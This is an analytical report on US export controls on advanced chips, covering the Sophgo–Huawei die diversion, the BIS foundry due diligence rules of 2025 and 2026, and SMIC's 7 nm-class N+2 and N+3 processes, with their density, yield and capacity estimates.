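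TSMC had notified the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin-mining machines. A die that TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a report to prove this. BIS still put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. *Moolenaar* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, calls Sophgo a front company through which Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo's denial is hard to reconcile with the matching dies, but the public evidence does not show how they got from one company to the other.

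The discovery also led TSMC to tell Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese customers that it would stop making their most advanced chips from 13 November 2024, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design and that most had probably reached Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials who put the number at more than two million. Neither published shipping records, so the number remains uncertain by at least a third. Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, combines two such dies in one package, so if none failed in packaging, two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs and three million for one and a half million.

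TechInsights then opened several samples of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made their dies too. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the samples also contained an older type of HBM. The finding came a year after the halt, but it doesn't necessarily mean there was a new leak, because Huawei could still have been using up dies that TSMC had made before October 2024.

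The teardowns do not disprove the earlier reports about SMIC. A teardown identifies only who made the dies in that sample, and Huawei may have sold other processors under the same name with dies from SMIC. But the teardowns do show that Huawei's sales could not be used to measure SMIC's output, because an unknown but probably large share of the silicon came from Taiwan.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would imply transactions of at least $500 million. TSMC replied that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. The Select Committee's August 2026 account mentions the dies but neither a penalty nor a settlement, which suggests that the case was still open.

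### The foundry due diligence rule

TSMC relied on what customers said about their chips, so it could make restricted dies for a customer that wasn't allowed to have them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was hard to fix. Contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a design file, and even when analysis was allowed, the file might not reveal the chip's performance. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company combine it with others in a more powerful package.

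In 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance limits. And a bare die has no HBM attached when it leaves the foundry, so the warning was of little use if the customer lied about the finished product.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 turned the burden of proof around. If a foundry made a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or with any non-planar transistor such as a FinFET, it had to presume that the chip was a controlled data-centre processor. It could overcome the presumption in three ways:

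1. The designer was on a list of 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, or was an "authorised" designer. Authorised designers had to have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS.
2. The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China, and attested that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
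3. One of 24 approved packaging companies did the same.

For packages without HBM, the limit was to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Chinese designers had to rely on packaging because no company headquartered in China could become an approved or authorised designer. BIS thought such companies might come under pressure to give foundries false information.

BIS does not count the actual transistors. It multiplies the area of the die by the density that the process can achieve. With the 91.2 MTr/mm² of N7's dense cells, a package reaches 30 billion transistors at 329 mm² of silicon. AMD's MI60, at 331 mm², would come out at 30.2 billion, although the die really has 13.2 billion. (AMD is an approved designer, so the limit doesn't apply to it.)

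A chip could meet the 30-billion-transistor limit and still be powerful enough to fall under export controls. A 329 mm² die on N7 with the A100's performance density would score about 1,990, enough for the strictest control under the 2023 test. TSMC still had to refuse such a chip if it knew the performance. The limit did rule out a die the size of the A100's, and it applied to the combined transistor count of everything in the package.

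The limit of 30 billion transistors hardly mattered for 16 nm chips. The 16 nm process fits about 28 million transistors per mm², less than a third of N7's density, so a chip would need nearly 1,100 mm² to reach the limit, which is more than a scanner can print as one die. A Chinese company with an ordinary 16 nm car chip could therefore clear the presumption just by using an approved packager.

### Doubt about whether the rule applied

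BIS wrote the foundry rule to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had issued a few days earlier and which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry might still have to presume that a die sent to an unvetted designer outside China was an AI chip, but the presumption would have no effect if the worldwide licence requirement was no longer in force.

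John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, asked BIS in 2026 to confirm that the foundry rule still applied, though he acknowledged that many companies already read it that way. BIS had also acted as though the rule applied, extending the deadline for companies to apply for approved status from April to the end of December (BIS 2026). The doubt concerned companies that appeared to be based outside China but might be fronts, since customers openly based in China needed a licence for controlled chips in any case. Sophgo's dies had shown what one customer could obtain.

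### The rule of November 2026

BIS settled the matter with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but it also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and gives designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the foundry presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remaining ways depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

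The change affected Chinese designers immediately. TSMC could no longer check the technical characteristics of certain Chinese designs and accept those that fell outside the controls, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). The article, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says TSMC ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Chinese designers may generally use only 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also to check customers' shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through foreign subsidiaries.

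In the same report, one source said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm technology until 19 November, two years after the notice to Alibaba and Baidu. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. They were not necessarily illegal, since the 2025 rule could allow a small enough chip.

The *Financial Times* reported that TSMC and Samsung, a South Korean company that also runs a foundry, had suspended some shipments. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing *Nikkei Asia*, reports that TSMC also held back shipments to some non-Chinese developers. One possible reason is that the new rule requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so designers there may have lost some of the same options.

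One argument for the tighter rule is that dies cannot be recalled once a customer has them, and Huawei obtained millions before anyone outside noticed. A foundry always knows which process it is using and can find out where a customer is headquartered, but it may never learn what a die will be used for. BIS also argues that the government needs oversight of companies that seek advanced production in third countries, and a licence application lets officials review an order before the wafers are made.

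The main objection is that the presumption covers far more than AI chips. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, points out that 16 and 14 nm are decade-old processes and that the rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. BIS can still license such chips, but carmakers can't get the parts they need until the licence arrives.

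The Sophgo case supports this part of the rule less than it appears to, because TSMC made those dies before the 2025 rule existed. The case shows that trusting the customer failed, but it doesn't show that checks by approved packagers did. BIS may know of later evasion through packaging, but there is no public evidence of it. The objection is especially strong for single dies at 16 nm, because even the largest would stay below the old transistor limit. At 7 nm the tighter rule is easier to defend, since a die under that limit could still have the performance density of an A100.

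## SMIC's 7 nm processes without EUV

As Chinese designers lost access to TSMC, they turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC cannot buy EUV scanners, but it has developed three generations of 7 nm-class process, N+1, N+2 and N+3, using only DUV. The company says little about them, so most public information comes from research firms that buy products and cut open the chips.

### From a Bitcoin miner to phone processors

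N+1 became public in July 2022, when TechInsights found it in the MinerVA7, a Bitcoin mining machine. According to *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (Manners, 2022), SMIC had by then been shipping the chip for a year. A mining chip repeats one small circuit many times and needs very little memory, so this one was an easy first product and did not prove that SMIC could make a complete processor.

In September 2023 TechInsights took apart Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone and identified its processor, the Kirin 9000S, as a product of SMIC's N+2 process. Markings on the 107 mm² die pointed to SMIC. The features were too small for SMIC's 14 nm process and too large for a 5 nm one, and the pitches of the gates, fins and lowest wires fitted the 7 nm class. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* adds that this was the first 7 nm-class process from a Chinese foundry in which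 the firm had found everything a full processor needs, including SRAM.

The Kirin 9000S is only 2% larger than its predecessor, which TSMC had made at 5 nm, but that doesn't mean N+2 is nearly as dense as TSMC's process, because Huawei put less on the chip. It dropped one of the three AI cores, for example, and Ahmad and Wagner think it did so to save area.

N+3 appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of the 7 nm-class process that is still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

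### N+3 compared with N6

The most detailed public measurements come from Ahmad and Wagner's teardown, published in June 2026. They sliced a Kirin 9030 across the fins and across the gates, imaged the slices with a transmission electron microscope, and did the same to the Helio G99, their reference for N6. They made only a handful of cuts, so differences of about a nanometre mean little. They did not cut open an N+2 chip, so the N+2 column below is calculated mostly from the percentages by which they say N+3 shrank.

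| | N+2 | N+3 | N6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 wire pitch | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Likely patterning of M0 | SADP | SAQP | SADP |
| M1 wire pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M1 wires to gates | 3:2 | 3:2 | 1:1 |
| M2 wire pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

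The density of N+2 is an estimate that assumes its cells span the same number of gate pitches as N+3 cells. If they span more, N+2 is less dense than estimated.

N+3 is 5% denser than N6. The gate pitches are equal, so the entire difference comes from cell height, which is 228 nm on N+3 and 240 nm on N6. To make the cells that short, SMIC used two fins per transistor, as TSMC does in N6's dense cells. Fewer fins take up less height but carry less current. SMIC also moved the gate contact, the metal plug that connects a gate to the wiring. N6 places the plug beside the working transistor, where it needs its own strip of the cell. SMIC placed it directly over the active part of the gate, which removed some of the height that strip needed.

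The shorter cell also has to hold five M0 wires between the power lines at its top and bottom, where N+2 and N6 have four, so SMIC needed a 32.5 nm pitch. Double patterning would have required mandrels at 65 nm, below the 71 nm physical limit of an immersion scanner. SMIC used quadruple patterning instead, which only requires the scanner to print at 130 nm but produces less even wires. Ahmad and Wagner found M0 wires that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, in trenches that narrow towards the bottom. SMIC stayed with double patterning for M1, whose 38 nm pitch needs mandrels at 76 nm, the finest pitch TSMC printed in one exposure on N7.

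M0 lines on N+3 are more closely spaced than the 36 nm Intel uses in its Panther Lake processors, which are made on the far newer 18A process. M0 spacing is a poor basis for comparing the two processes as a whole, because M0 only connects points inside a cell and Intel can space it more loosely by carrying power on the back of the wafer. N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A's densest cells.

### What the density costs

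TSMC used EUV on N6 partly to remove masks and process steps, whereas SMIC reached the same density by adding them. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* notes that each extra exposure can introduce defects, and considers N+3 so expensive that SMIC can probably make it only with subsidies. SMIC is also at a disadvantage in alignment, since ASML's best immersion scanner places one pattern on another to within less than 1 nm, while a model approved for China achieves 1.6 nm. SMIC does not publish its wafer costs, so the extra cost is unknown.

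The Kirin 9030 is also inefficient. Ahmad and Wagner report that its fastest core draws 4.5 W, while Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 W, making it about 5.4 times as efficient. But Apple uses a newer TSMC process and a different design, so the gap cannot be attributed to N+3 alone. Apple's 5 nm M1 core from 2020 is a closer comparison, and it is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power.

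A fair comparison of N+3 and N6 would need the same core made on both, but SMIC's process appears to offer designers less. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of cell in the Kirin 9030, whereas N6 also has high-performance cells with three fins for the circuits that limit a chip's speed. Two of the Kirin's three kinds of core could not hold their rated maximum frequency, possibly because of heat, power or stability.

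### Whether SMIC copied N7

The claim that SMIC copied TSMC was first made about N+1. In July 2022 TechInsights said its first images suggested "a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology", as Manners reported. Others later applied the claim to N+2. For example, heise online writes that N+2 "is said to be" a close copy of N7, without naming a source.

The measured dimensions do not support the later version. N+2 has a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm, compared with 57 nm and 240 nm for N7's dense cells. N+2 also has three M1 wires for every two gates, and Ahmad and Wagner's list of TSMC processes that used this ratio does not include N7. Both processes have an M0 pitch of about 40 nm, but this is weak evidence of copying, because any foundry without EUV has a reason to stop at the limit of double patterning.

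One TSMC process with the 3:2 ratio is N7+, whose main customer was Huawei. SMIC could have taken the ratio from N7+, or Huawei's engineers could have preferred it. SMIC could not have reproduced N7+ step by step, because TSMC made up to four of its layers with EUV.

Dimensions also can't show whether SMIC borrowed individual etching recipes or materials. Comparing complete process flows would be a better test, and TechInsights has reconstructed the flow for N+2 and, in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, for N+3. None of these measurements confirm or refute the original claim, which was about a different process, N+1, and rested on early images.

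### Which Ascend chips SMIC makes

SMIC's part in the Ascend 910B and 910C is hard to determine because Huawei also had the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. Reports also differ on which SMIC process was used. Tom's Hardware gives the area of the 910B's compute die as 665.61 mm² and reports that SMIC is believed to make it on N+1. The 910C consists of two 910B dies, but the *Financial Times*, as cited in Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, reports that it is made on N+2. SMIC may have moved the die from one process to the other, or one of the reports may be wrong.

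Huawei's Ascend 950, designed for 2026, has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, expects SMIC to make these dies on N+3. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the latest Ascend chips use N+3. Neither Epoch AI nor Nikkei Asia cites a teardown.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger than phone chips and yields would be too low. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) acknowledged that smaller dies combined by advanced packaging could reach reasonable yields. Huawei took roughly this approach with the 950, so the reports of N+3 are plausible, though the process may still lose money on such chips.

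### What the reported yields imply

Most public yield figures date from 2025 and concern the large 910-series dies. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a 20% yield figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). According to Wccftech, the bank Mizuho estimated about 30% for 2025. *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, also from Wccftech, reports that Morgan Stanley expected 30% by the end of 2025. The *Financial Times* reported nearly 40% for the 910C, with a target of 60%.

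The random-defect formula turns each yield into a defect density. For a yield of 30% on a die of 6.656 cm²:

D = −ln(0.30) / 6.656 ≈ 0.18 defects per cm²

| Reported yield | Estimate from | Defects per cm² | Multiple of N7's 0.09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | CSIS | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| 30% | Mizuho, Morgan Stanley | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 40% | *Financial Times* | 0.14 | 1.5 |

At N7's 0.09 defects per cm², the same die would yield 55%. SMIC was therefore well behind TSMC, but its 20 to 40% yield was low mainly because the die is so large. At 0.18 defects per cm², a 140 mm² phone chip like the Kirin 9030 would yield 78%. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend because this difference in yield made phone chips better business.

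The calculation assumes that "yield" means the share of flawless dies. If Huawei also sells dies with faulty cores switched off, the true defect density is higher than the table shows.

By the same formula, Huawei's smaller dies give it more processors per wafer. About 80 of the 910B's dies fit on a wafer, so a 30% yield gives 24 good ones, enough for 12 Ascend 910Cs. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², and at the same defect density 49% of them work, enough for 35 Ascend 950s. N+3 is newer and harder to manufacture, but even with twice as many defects, a wafer would supply enough dies for 17.

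There is no measured yield for N+3. In a worked example, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Kirin die on N+2, which implies 0.26 defects per cm², slightly worse than the CSIS figure. At that defect density, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work. Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, gets about one good chip in five at SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware.

### How many wafers SMIC makes

Estimates of wafer volume differ even more. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Nikkei Asia reported in February 2026 that all of China produced fewer than 20,000 and aimed for 100,000 within one or two years. (The article gives no period, but the industry counts wafers by the month.) Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025 was 7,000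 a month for AI chips alone, mostly Ascend.

Huawei's phone sales offer a rough check. The company has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (Yicai Global, October 2026). If each contained a 137 mm² die and 70% of the dies worked, Huawei needed about 310,000 wafers, or 8,400 a month over 37 months. Adding Morgan Stanley's 7,000 gives about 15,000 a month. This total fits Nikkei Asia's figure better, at least as a measure of wafers finished in 2025. SMIC may have installed more equipment than it was using, and monthly volume has probably grown since. The *Financial Times* reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce (2025).

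Whichever figure is right, memory seems to limit Huawei more than logic wafers do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about 1.07 million of them 950s. At 17 to 35 chips per wafer, those 950s need only 2,600 to 5,300 wafers a month. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues agree that the bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which China has only begun to make in quantity. About half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory instead. Huawei acknowledged in September that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

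### Competition for SMIC's capacity

Other designers have a harder time getting wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. According to Nikkei Asia's sources, central and local governments help allocate it. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Sugon, and then smaller firms such as Moore Threads and MetaX. This order would explain why analysts name different bottlenecks, since Huawei gets enough wafers but runs short of memory, while firms with lower priority run short of both.

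SMIC's accounts reflect strong demand. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect "fairer pricing". Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8% of it from China. These totals include SMIC's much larger business in older processes, so they don't show how much 7 nm contributed. TSMC's halt in November will probably increase demand further.

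More capacity may come from outside SMIC. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that three factories dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of 2026 and could together produce more than SMIC did at the time of the report. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, is also preparing a 7 nm process at its subsidiary Huali (HLMC) in Shanghai, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* adds that Huawei is helping and that Huali plans several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

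Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC on government orders. They give no source, but heise online had independently considered it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process. A licence would also help explain how HLMC could be ready so soon after starting research in 2025. Such a licence would weaken any US restriction aimed at SMIC alone, although HLMC would still need scanners and would have to raise its own yields.

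### Two readings of the export controls

One reading is that the controls failed, because SMIC makes the chips they were meant to prevent. James writes in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that the sanctions were meant to hold Chinese factories to the 14 nm generation or older. Withholding EUV could not achieve this, because 7 nm chips can be made without it, as TSMC had already shown with N7. The controls on other equipment also had gaps. Patel and colleagues note that China could still buy immersion scanners capable of 7 nm, even for some of SMIC's plants. CSIS found that two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, had told American suppliers they would use their tools only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, and had then legally bought tools that SMIC needed.

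The other reading is that the controls made 7 nm chips scarce, late and costly. In April 2024 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the Kirin 9000S showed the controls were working because it was "years behind" American chips (Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*). Raimondo was defending her own department's policy, but later evidence supports her view. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and concludes that the controls made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive".

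The timing partly supports each reading. SMIC's N+2 reached phones five years after TSMC's N7 entered production, at about the same density, and N+3 came five years after N6. SMIC therefore matched TSMC's earlier pace without EUV. It was already behind TSMC before the controls, so they cannot explain the whole delay.

The next step, a future N+4 process, looks harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that it could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, which Huawei's phones used in 2020. They expect it to need an M2 pitch of about 35 nm. Double patterning would then require mandrels at a 70 nm pitch, just below the physical minimum, so SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning on that layer too. Epoch AI expects N+4 in Ascend chips in late 2028, eight years after TSMC's equivalent.
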